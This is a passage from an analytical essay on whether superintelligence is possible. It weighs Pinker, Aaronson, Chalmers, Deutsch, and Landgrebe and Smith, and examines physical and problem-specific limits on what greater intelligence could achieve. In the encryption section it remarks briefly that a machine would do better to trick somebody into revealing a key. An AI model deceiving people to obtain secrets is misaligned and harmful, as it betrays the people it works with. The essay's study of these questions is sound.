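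The second is usually true. Aaronson's Einstein is a partial exception, because it points to a mechanism that has already worked once (a brain) and to something engineers know how to do with programs (run them faster). If a brain is a physical system that a computer can simulate, the example is a reasonable argument that something like it is possible. But it doesn't show how to build it, because nobody has the wiring of Einstein's brain. As Aaronson noted, the pathologist who removed the brain used warm formaldehyde, which spoiled the chance of recovering the wiring.

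The third premise is ambiguous. Pinker may mean that engineers must be able to describe how a greater mind would think before they can build one. That is false, because a technology needs a mechanism that works, but its makers need not understand that mechanism. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it reduces pain and inflammation in 1971. Farmers who knew no genetics reliably produced heavier cattle for centuries by breeding from the best animals in each generation. Pinker may instead mean only that engineers need some procedure that produces a greater mind. That is true, and the question is whether they have such a procedure.

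The conclusion follows from the second reading of the premise and is important, but it covers only what we can infer from imagining a greater mind. Pinker went further and said that we will almost certainly never meet a real-life Superman, meaning that the same holds for superintelligence. That claim needs evidence that superintelligence itself is unlikely.

Aaronson compared AI forecasts with the pandemic, recalling that in February 2020 serious people looked for reasons why a naive extrapolation of Covid cases must be wrong, and by March they saw that it was right. But epidemiologists knew that cases were multiplying because each infected person was infecting several others, and they knew what would eventually slow the growth, so they could say how far to trust the curve. Pinker objected to comparing growth in infections with growth in intelligence, and he was right that the comparison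 assumes a mechanism for AI that forecasters still have to supply.

### "If and then", and machines that exist only on paper

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a related mistake in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with a conditional, such as "if implants could one day multiply people's memory, society would have to decide who gets them". A few pages later the writer drops the "if" and wants society to decide now, though nothing in between has shown that the implants are more likely. Nordmann also complained that such writing uses up moral attention that existing technologies need.

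The July exchange has a small instance of this, where Aaronson asks "What happens when the devices can do everything important that we can do". He uses "when" although he had said that he didn't know whether it would happen. In fairness, he immediately asks Pinker for a prediction, and whether he expects it to take thousands of years or less than a century.

A conditional claim can be worth acting on even if its condition is unlikely to be met. Chalmers sensibly says that a one per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. But the one per cent estimate needs some basis other than a vivid description of the explosion.

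The engineer K. Eric Drexler defended a more disciplined way of thinking about machines that nobody can yet build. In what he called exploratory engineering, one designs a machine on paper using only established physics, leaves generous margins for error, and calculates whether it would work. The aim is to show what is possible, without saying when anyone will build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is a good early case. In 1903 he published the equation

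$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed a rocket gains, $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its masses with full and with empty tanks. Staying in a low orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4, the rocket must weigh $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much full as empty, before allowing for air resistance and gravity. That is difficult but clearly not absurd, and anyone could check it decades before Sputnik flew in 1957.

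Drexler's own subject was molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build things by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized the idea. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out the stiffness, friction and error rates of gears, bearings and robot arms made of a few thousand to a few million atoms. Living cells showed that something similar is possible, since ribosomes assemble proteins from coded instructions. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a robot's molecular "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms where they were wanted, and Drexler answered that his designs didn't use such fingers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and error rates such manufacturing would eventually reach. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has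 built a general-purpose molecular assembler.

Drexler had detailed designs for the finished machines, but chemists lacked the tools to make the first one. This doesn't refute his calculations, which were about whether the machines were possible, but it does show that specifying a mechanism isn't enough to show how to build it either.

Nobody has published a technical design for superintelligence comparable to Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Brain emulation comes nearest, because its advocates can estimate how much detail a simulation would need. Chalmers allows a century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings, but says these guesses "are not science". Machine learning is in almost the opposite position to Drexler's work. Nobody has a design for a superintelligent network, but thousands of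 engineers know how to train networks, and the networks have been getting better.

### Extendible methods

That is the situation Chalmers's argument was made for. He doesn't start from the image of a greater mind. He starts from the supposition that somebody has already built a human-level one, and asks what they could do next. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers sets out the step in this way, with AI again standing for the average human level or above and AI+ for anything beyond the best human:

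1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will be able to extend the method soon after.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon after be AI+, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

He says the second and third premises follow from the definition of an extendible method, which is one that is easy to improve. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise.

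Chalmers's contrast cases show that requiring an extendible method isn't trivial. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence every day, but, as he remarks, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a better copy is no cleverer. Engineers might get further by modifying the copies or by learning from them how thinking works, but that would be a second method. He considers this enough for his purpose, because a method that can't be extended may still help people find one that can.

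A third case came from a teacher in one of his audiences, who suggested that Good's argument ought to apply to teaching. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, including training teachers, so we should expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that we know how to train ordinary teachers, but it is far from obvious that any simple extension of that training would produce a superteacher. Pinker's example of steroids has a similar limit. Steroids improve athletes up to a point, after which higher doses mostly do harm. But machines far stronger than any athlete exist, because hydraulics can be scaled up in a way that muscles can't. The limit on steroids applies to one method of increasing strength, and it would be a mistake to infer a limit on strength in general.

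The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answers that "small finite extendibility is enough" at this stage. He relies on better methods only for the later step to superintelligence, and he argues that more intelligent systems would find those methods themselves.

The first AI in the argument may be no better than an average person, but AI+ has to surpass the best. A method that improved the first system slightly would meet the definition of "extendible" and might still leave it below most professors. The third premise therefore doesn't follow from the definition alone. It also requires the method to keep working across the whole human range. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one task to another.

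The philosopher Prinz raises another objection in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, where he claims that the argument proves both too much and too little. It proves too much because, if intelligent beings reliably go on to create superintelligence, some have presumably done so already. He combines this with Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which advanced beings would create so many simulated minds that we are probably among them. Our creators would then have a motive to destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. The argument proves too little because humanity may end first from more ordinary causes, such as disease, environmental destruction or war.

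Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but thinks Prinz's use of it is flawed. He expects that superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations unobserved and collect the statistics afterwards, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, and that unobserved simulations would pose little danger to these beings. He accepts the point about ordinary disasters because his conclusion already excludes them. This defence is fair, but it limits his conclusion to what would happen if nothing intervened. Anybody who repeats the conclusion as a statement about what will happen has made Nordmann's mistake.

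Neither of these objections challenges the extendible-method premise, but doubts about general intelligence might. *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists Prinz among those who question the concept, and if general intelligence does not exist, the premise seems to refer to nothing. Chalmers can restate his case in terms of a specific capacity, such as programming ability. The restated version is easier to test, but it yields a better programmer, and a better mind overall only if other abilities improve along with programming.

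### Is training a neural network an extendible method?

Chalmers thought in 2010 that machine learning could probably be improved to produce more intelligent systems, since people could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. He did not think faster computers would be enough. He wrote that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

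Aaronson had once been more scathing. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), a blog post, quotes his admission that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought the theory that human-level AI would appear once computers matched the brain's processing power was one of the stupidest he had come across. He used to say that computing power wasn't "magical pixie dust" and that working out what to do with it might take centuries or millennia of research, which is very close to Pinker's complaint. He changed his mind because of deep learning's results. Aaronson says that a decade earlier it was far from obvious that known methods, run on much faster computers and much bigger datasets, would work as spectacularly as they did on such a variety of problems.

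Neural networks can be extended because of how they are trained. A program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this billions of times. Nobody has to work out how the network should solve the problem. To get a better network, developers can add parameters, examples or computing time, or improve the training procedure. Like the cattle breeders, they don't need to understand what they already have to do this. Pinker wrote in June 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. People now routinely use its successors for all three.

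Chalmers's definition also includes the word "easily", and making models bigger meets that condition less clearly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out in a comment on the June debate that making a model ten times bigger usually makes it only somewhat better. He added that the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size. Each example costs more to process in a bigger model, and bigger models need more examples. Making a model 100 times bigger would therefore multiply the cost of training by 10,000, turning a $10 million run into a $100 billion one. Increasing size is an extendible method but an expensive one, and developers have had to find cheaper improvements as well.

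A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. This partly resembles brain emulation, where each improvement produces only a closer copy of us, because a perfect imitation of an average essay is still an average essay. But a model learns from millions of authors at once, and predicting what they write can be harder than writing it was. For example, predicting the result printed in a scientific paper is harder than copying it down after doing the experiment. Developers can also train networks by rewarding success directly, and human performance doesn't set the target when a computer can check the answer. Aaronson mentions the program that came to beat all humans at Go without training on any human game.

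Many other goals have no equivalent of the rules of Go. Pinker's best example in the July exchange was medicine. He said that nobody would cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. No such collection exists. A network might still help by proposing drugs or experiments, but somebody would have to test them, and training could improve the network only as fast as the results came in.

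This removes part of Pinker's critique. Developers have a procedure that has repeatedly produced more capable systems, so forecasting that it will produce better ones is no longer fantasy. The procedure may still not lead to superintelligence, because it could keep improving some abilities and stall on others. Pinker's own expectation therefore remains plausible. In a February 2023 interview, quoted by a commenter in the forum discussion *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), he said that we "probably always will have" devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others. That prediction about the method's limits needs evidence just as much as the prediction that machines will surpass us at everything.

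## Whether human intelligence is near a ceiling

Developers can keep improving minds only if better ones are possible. Whether much better minds are possible is a separate question from whether neural networks or any other method will produce them.

The usual argument that minds more intelligent than ours are possible is that nothing makes the human level special. The brain evolved under limits that have little to do with how intelligent a mind can be. A newborn's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. The adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and our ancestors had to find that energy as food. Nerve signals are slow because they depend on ions crossing membranes. A computer in a warehouse faces other limits, but it would be a coincidence if they stopped it at exactly the human level.

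Bostrom also argues in *Superintelligence* that we may be close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation. People went from farming to computers in about 12,000 years, which is too short for natural selection to have changed the brain much. McDermott, who doubts that superintelligence is possible, agrees that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for such a civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers builds on that concession, saying it would be "extremely surprising" if evolution had nearly exhausted what computation can do, though he admits he has no knockdown argument.

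This is a good argument against a ceiling near the human level for all possible machines. But a particular method could still stall near that level, especially if it learns from what humans have written. The argument also doesn't establish how far beyond human intelligence machines could go.

### What digital hardware adds

Bostrom estimates that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200 million metres per second.

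These figures compare the speed of components, not the speed of thought. The brain has some 86 billion neurons working at once, and a large language model does billions of calculations for every word it writes. Such a model typically writes around fifty words a second, about twenty times faster than a person speaks, which is a big advantage but far less than a factor of ten million.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with more computing power. They don't sort them by Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but it is useful to do so:

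| Advantage | What it allows | What it mainly increases |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Doing the same thinking sooner, or more of it in parallel | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in view and in store | Quality |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, or spreading over several | None directly, but it makes the others easier to increase |
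| Exact copying | Starting new instances that already know everything the original learned | Number |
| Shared experience | Pooling what many instances learn | Number, and perhaps quality |

Memory is the clearest case of a difference in quality. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and some discoveries depend on combining facts that no single person knows. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups, and someone who read only one would not have made the connection by reading faster. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

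But a large memory may make it harder to form deep concepts. Genewein and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form such concepts partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. They have to find short summaries that capture what matters, while a machine that can store and transmit all the data has less need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing can reason with human abstractions to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether this solves the problem.

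Pooling experience also has a limit, because a system can't always learn how to act by observing others. Suppose a system studies a million records of doctors treating patients. If the doctors gave a certain drug mostly to patients who were already recovering, the drug will look more effective than it is. A million copies of the system that share those records will make the same mistake, and they could correct it only by trying the drug or learning why the doctors chose it.

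### A narrow range, a larger brain and a lot of culture

Yudkowsky has argued that people misjudge how far intelligence could exceed ours because they picture a scale from a village idiot to Einstein. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, he says the two would be almost indistinguishable on a scale that covered all possible minds. He reasons that complex organs depend on many genes working together. Because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, a species can keep such an organ only if nearly all its members have the genes for it. Einstein and the village idiot therefore have the same brain parts, arranged in the same way.

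This is a good reason to think that human brains are similar, but it doesn't show that people perform similarly. Most people will never prove a new theorem, while the mathematician Paul Erdős published about 1,500 papers. Without an agreed scale for performance, "narrow" can only describe the range of brain designs. That still supports Yudkowsky's case, because if small differences between brains go with large differences in achievement, a mind with a different design might achieve far more than any human.

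Other primates provide the best biological evidence on what a larger brain does. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brains into a uniform mixture and counted the cell nuclei. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, and she calculated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain weight. The human brain's 86 billion neurons are roughly the number expected for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and about three times the estimate for a chimpanzee. She concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

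Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated that a primate with a brain and body like ours would have to eat for more than nine hours a day if it lived on raw food. They think cooking lifted that limit. If so, brains stopped growing because of the energy they needed, not because more neurons had stopped helping.

But neuron counts explain only part of the differences in intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which in elephants probably helps to control the trunk. Even in the cortex, a 2014 study counted about 37 billion neurons in a pilot whale, roughly twice as many as in a person. Among humans, brain volume correlates with IQ at only about 0.24, according to a 2015 meta-analysis, so it accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. More neurons of the right kind, connected in the right way, probably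 help, but nobody knows what a primate brain with 250 billion neurons could do.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a rival explanation of human success in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that we dominate the planet mainly because we learn from one another, so that techniques improve over generations without anyone understanding all of them. His examples include explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in central Australia, although the Yandruwandha people had shown them an edible fern called nardoo. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know how to prepare the fern and apparently skipped steps that make it safe to live on.

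Henrich also relies on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but far better at copying a solution they had been shown. However, the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them, while many of the apes were adults.

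If Henrich is right, comparing humans with chimpanzees exaggerates what extra individual intelligence can do. *Homo sapiens* existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, which fits his account better than the idea that civilisation began as soon as brains allowed it. His account weakens the case for quality superintelligence but strengthens the case for collective superintelligence, because machines can also inherit human culture and build on it. When the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed the role of culture in intelligence, Chalmers similarly replied that AI could have a culture built in. Genewein and colleagues expect that systems that exchange what they have learned directly, without compressing it into speech, would eventually develop their culture much faster than we do.

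### Are people already universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a superhuman mind, in the sense most people intend, is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he points out that some systems become universal through a small change. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger numbers, while a place-value system can write any number using the same ten digits. Computers made a similar jump, because any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory.

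Deutsch argues that people have made this jump in explaining things. If a greater mind could explain some part of nature that we never could, that part would be like the supernatural to us, and he sees no good reason to believe in such a thing. He concludes that a machine could think only the kind of thoughts that people can, though perhaps faster and with more memory, and that people could use technology to gain both advantages.

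Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument that ordinary computers could never create a superintelligence because it would have to belong to a more powerful class of machine. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously within a single class, "from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein". Deutsch could object that mice and apes never made the jump to explanation, but ordinary people did, and most of them would not have discovered general relativity.

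Deutsch would attribute that difference to ideas and interests, which other people can acquire. That may be true, but universality only guarantees what someone can do with unlimited time. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any computer program, but at one step a second they would need 63 years to do what a 2-gigahertz processor does in one second. Memory imposes similar limits. The original proof classifying the finite simple groups, a kind of building block in algebra, filled more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone has ever understood all of it. A mind that could hold the whole proof in memory might find a shorter one.

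Humans with computers can keep up as long as the computer does the routine part and the human supplies the ideas. If machines also become better at proposing and judging explanations, the human contributes less and less. Deutsch's premise also has no proof comparable to Turing's proof that a universal computing machine exists, because nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to allow one. If he is right, we could in principle understand any discovery a machine explained to us, but machines could still make nearly all the discoveries.

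### Landgrebe and Smith on systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the ceiling for machines below the human level. They restate the argument of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in a natural and social environment. Such systems keep evolving, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states.
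2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce what human intelligence does.

They support the second step with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. These multipliers average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. If four players start with £100 each and get the four possible results of two tosses, they finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The mean has risen to £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. Over many rounds, nearly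 everyone's wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, because $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$.

Machine learning fits a model to past examples, and the usual guarantees that the model will work on new examples assume that both sets come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, because conversations, markets and societies keep moving into states that no earlier sample covered. A model that makes small errors on past data may therefore still make large ones in the future.

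Landgrebe and Smith also answer the objection that a computer could simulate a brain because a brain is a physical system. This objection relies on another of Deutsch's ideas, that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. They call this idea a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the governing equations and the initial state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, and that nobody could measure that state. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

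A line of algebra describes the gamble exactly, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their conclusion therefore depends on how far those systems lack patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. Weather is complex too, but forecasters can usefully predict it about a week ahead. In an earlier paper, from 2021, they argued that AI models could not emulate the shifting contexts and intentions of a dialogue. People now have long conversations with such models every day. This makes it harder to know what the argument rules out, though it doesn't refute the argument.

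They also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But a brain contains no complete model of the world or of itself, so acting intelligently can't require one. A perfect brain simulation would follow only one course of events, but so does every person. Developers don't need a complete model either, because they can improve a network without understanding how it works.

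The theory of AIXI also gives a reason to doubt that non-ergodicity is in itself a barrier. Genewein and colleagues note that its optimality results don't assume ergodic or unchanging environments, because the agent keeps revising its beliefs as it acts. This argument covers only what is possible in principle, since AIXI can't run on any computer. Genewein and colleagues say today's models are still weak at learning continually from new experience. Landgrebe and Smith have found a real difficulty for systems that stop learning after training, but they haven't shown that it is permanent. They also concede that flaws in benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

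### Can a system trained on human concepts form new ones?

More specifically, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that running a program can't produce consciousness. He says physical events in a chip count as symbols only because an experiencing agent, whom he calls a mapmaker, has assigned them a meaning. For example, an algorithm may group images of red things together, but he says this cluster isn't the concept of red unless someone has experienced red.

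Lerchner's argument does not by itself imply a ceiling on ability, since he expressly allows for a highly capable AGI that feels nothing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which extends his argument, also identifies machine consciousness as his main target.

The report by Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, contains the version about ability, which they call the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If the hypothesis is right, the quality of a single AI's ideas might stay near the human level, however fast the AI ran and however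 much it remembered.

Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as his main example too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he says that generative AI is good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof but lacks a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. On this view, even impressive results in mathematics may be weak evidence that AI can invent such hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof by OpenAI's systems about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but people had already formulated the equations and the question.

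The experimental evidence is thin. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) reports that image classifiers handled small versions of specially constructed pictures well, but that their accuracy fell abruptly to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, once the pictures passed a critical size. It presents this as evidence for the barrier, but the failure of certain classifiers on one artificial task falls far short of showing a general inability to form concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests whether models grasp simple ideas such as "above and below" in grid puzzles. Several openly available reasoning models did comparatively well on spatial ideas, though even the best model tested struggled to solve every version of a puzzle. The models' answers alone don't show which abstractions they formed, and people had chosen the concepts in advance.

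The Newton example is less convincing than it looks, because nobody in 1600 could have reasoned alone from the books of the day to general relativity either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed his in 1915. Between those dates, thousands of people made instruments, measured things and argued. A model that has only old books lacks the results of that work. It would be fairer to compare those people with a system that can do experiments, or at least to compare the model with one scholar shut in a library. Researchers have begun to train models only on old texts, so part of this question can be tested.

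Chess also provides a counterexample, though in a narrow field. AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from its network that human games didn't contain, made puzzles from them and gave these to four top grandmasters, who then solved more new puzzles of the same kind. Lerchner might deny that such patterns are concepts, but they helped people play better, which is what matters for the question of ability. Unlike a physicist, AlphaZero had exact rules and learned the result of every game immediately.

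Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier, but they warn that it could be slow. New ideas about nature must be tested in the physical world, and a faster computer doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or an organism's growth. The barrier is plausible as a limit on systems that learn mostly from text, but much less so as a limit on machines in general.

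### How far above the brain the physical limits lie

Physics does set ceilings. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ costs at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's principle. At body temperature the cost is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so 20 watts, the power of a brain, would pay for nearly $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, though he thought the figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. If each operation erased a thousand bits, a computer at Landauer's limit would still do nearly 7,000 times as much as the brain on the same power. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do better still.

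Today's chips are less energy-efficient than the brain. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, does about $10^{15}$ operations a second but draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. Machines make up for this by using more power, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains.

Other limits are too remote to matter much. Bremermann's limit allows about $10^{50}$ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, which is about $10^{35}$ times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. But a computer near that limit would have to turn its whole mass into energy for computing, and the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram version would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information fits into a given space, is about $10^{42}$ bits for an object with the size and mass of a brain. If the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses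 each store about five bits, the brain holds fewer than $10^{15}$ bits.

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could be as closely connected as a brain. A machine that thought a thousand times faster, with its parts equally well connected, could be only 300 metres across. Long before reaching this limit, engineers have to deal with the time chips spend waiting for data from memory and from one another. Genewein and colleagues expect these delays to bring diminishing returns without new kinds of hardware.

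None of this establishes how much extra computing would increase intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits don't even settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, and that some problems may be too hard for any mind.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The case against a human ceiling is strongest for speed superintelligence, because the laws of physics allow much faster hardware. Deutsch accepts that machines could think faster than people. Landgrebe and Smith must reject this possibility, but only because they think there will never be a human-level program to speed up.

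Collective superintelligence also seems very likely to be possible. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, "at least" when one counts collectives, and they think even the abstraction barrier might not prevent collective superintelligence. How much adding members helps depends on the task and on how different the members are. Suppose a thousand systems vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority will almost never be wrong if their errors are independent, but it will be right only 60 per cent of the time if they are identical copies that always make the same errors. Much of the variety in human societies arises without planning, while AI developers would have to create it deliberately.

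The main question about quality superintelligence is how far beyond human intelligence a mind could go. It would be very surprising if no possible mind could have better ideas than Einstein, given how evolution built his brain and how little a person can hold in mind at once. But the comparison between humans and chimpanzees does not separate the effects of larger brains from those of culture, and it does not extend beyond humans. No one has measured a general mind above the human level, and there is no tested theory of what one would be like. The claim that a mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice may be true, but for now it is speculation.

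## How much more intelligence could achieve

The achievements of a mind far beyond ours would depend on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a system can achieve for a given increase in intelligence. Since intelligence has no agreed unit, nobody can draw these returns as a single curve. But for a particular problem, we can compare the best that people do now with the best that anyone could do. An adult who plays noughts and crosses carefully never loses, so a superintelligence could only draw with them. There is far more left to gain in medicine, though it is hard to know how much of that depends on thinking.

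Some problems have limits of their own, which no increase in intelligence removes.

### Limits that come from the problem

Weather is the standard example of chaos, in which small differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. A forecast that starts with an error of $e_0$ then has, after $t$ days, an error of

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/2}$$

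To forecast the weather twenty days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would have to measure today's atmosphere about a thousand times ($2^{10}$) more precisely. Thinking harder about the existing measurements would not help much.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be usefully forecast about ten days ahead, and that cutting the errors in the starting data to a tenth would add at most five days. Some researchers dispute how firm the limit is. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from GraphCast,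 an AI weather model, but only by using the weather that followed to work out the starting conditions.

Computational complexity sets another limit, because some problems seem to need an enormous number of steps however clever the method. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Just 20 cities allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that every method will become impractically slow on some long lists.

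That belief concerns the worst case, and typical cases are much easier. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Ordinary programs usually find routes within a few per cent of the shortest for the lists of stops that delivery firms care about. A superintelligence could shorten these routes only slightly, because they are already close to the shortest possible.

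Encryption is different, because its designers look for problems that are hard in the typical case as well as the worst case. A 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to get through them all. Unless it found a flaw in the encryption method, it would do better to trick somebody into revealing the key.

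Other knowledge comes only from experiments. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them, expecting to save lives. Researchers compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A better mind might have suspected the danger, but it could not have worked out those death rates from what anyone knew beforehand.

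Trials also need enough patients to detect a drug's effect. If a drug cuts deaths from 10 to 8 per cent, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. More intelligent researchers would need the same number for a simple trial of this design.

In some games, the best humans play almost perfectly. The draughts champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the version of draughts Tinsley played ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. So even a perfect machine could have done little better than draw against him. Chess, however, turned out to allow much better play than that of the best humans.

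Each of these limits applies to a particular problem, and an intelligent system may be able to solve a different one that would serve the same purpose. For example, someone who can't predict next month's rain can still build a reservoir. So no one of these limits shows that a superintelligence would be powerless in that field. But an easier problem may not always be available, and for many diseases there may be no way to avoid a clinical trial.

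### When only part of the work gets faster

Most projects combine thinking with waiting for something else. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same reasoning works for research. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of a project and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

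Take a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two of experiments. At 100 times the speed, the thinking takes 29 days, but the experiments still take two years. With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 100$, $S$ is 1/0.208, or about 4.8. Eliminating the remaining 29 days would raise $S$ only to 1/0.2, so faster thinking can never make the project more than 5 times faster.

The result depends heavily on the share of thinking, which I have simply assumed here.

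Thinking takes up close to 100 per cent of the time in pure mathematics. In a drug's final trials it might take up only a tenth, in which case infinitely fast thought would make the work only 1.1 times faster.

The formula also assumes that the experiments stay the same, but people who think better choose better experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 vials is contaminated. A technician who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If she mixes drops from half of the vials and tests the mixture, a single result rules out 500 of them. By halving the remaining vials each time, she finds the bad one in at most ten tests, about a fiftieth as many. No method can guarantee finding it in fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no results can form only 512 patterns, which is too few to tell 1,000 vials apart.

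If better choices divide the time spent on experiments by $r$, the formula becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)/r + p/s}$$

For the ten-year project, this makes a large difference:

| Experiments take | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Most that faster thinking could give |
|---|---|---|
| The full two years | 4.8 | 5 |
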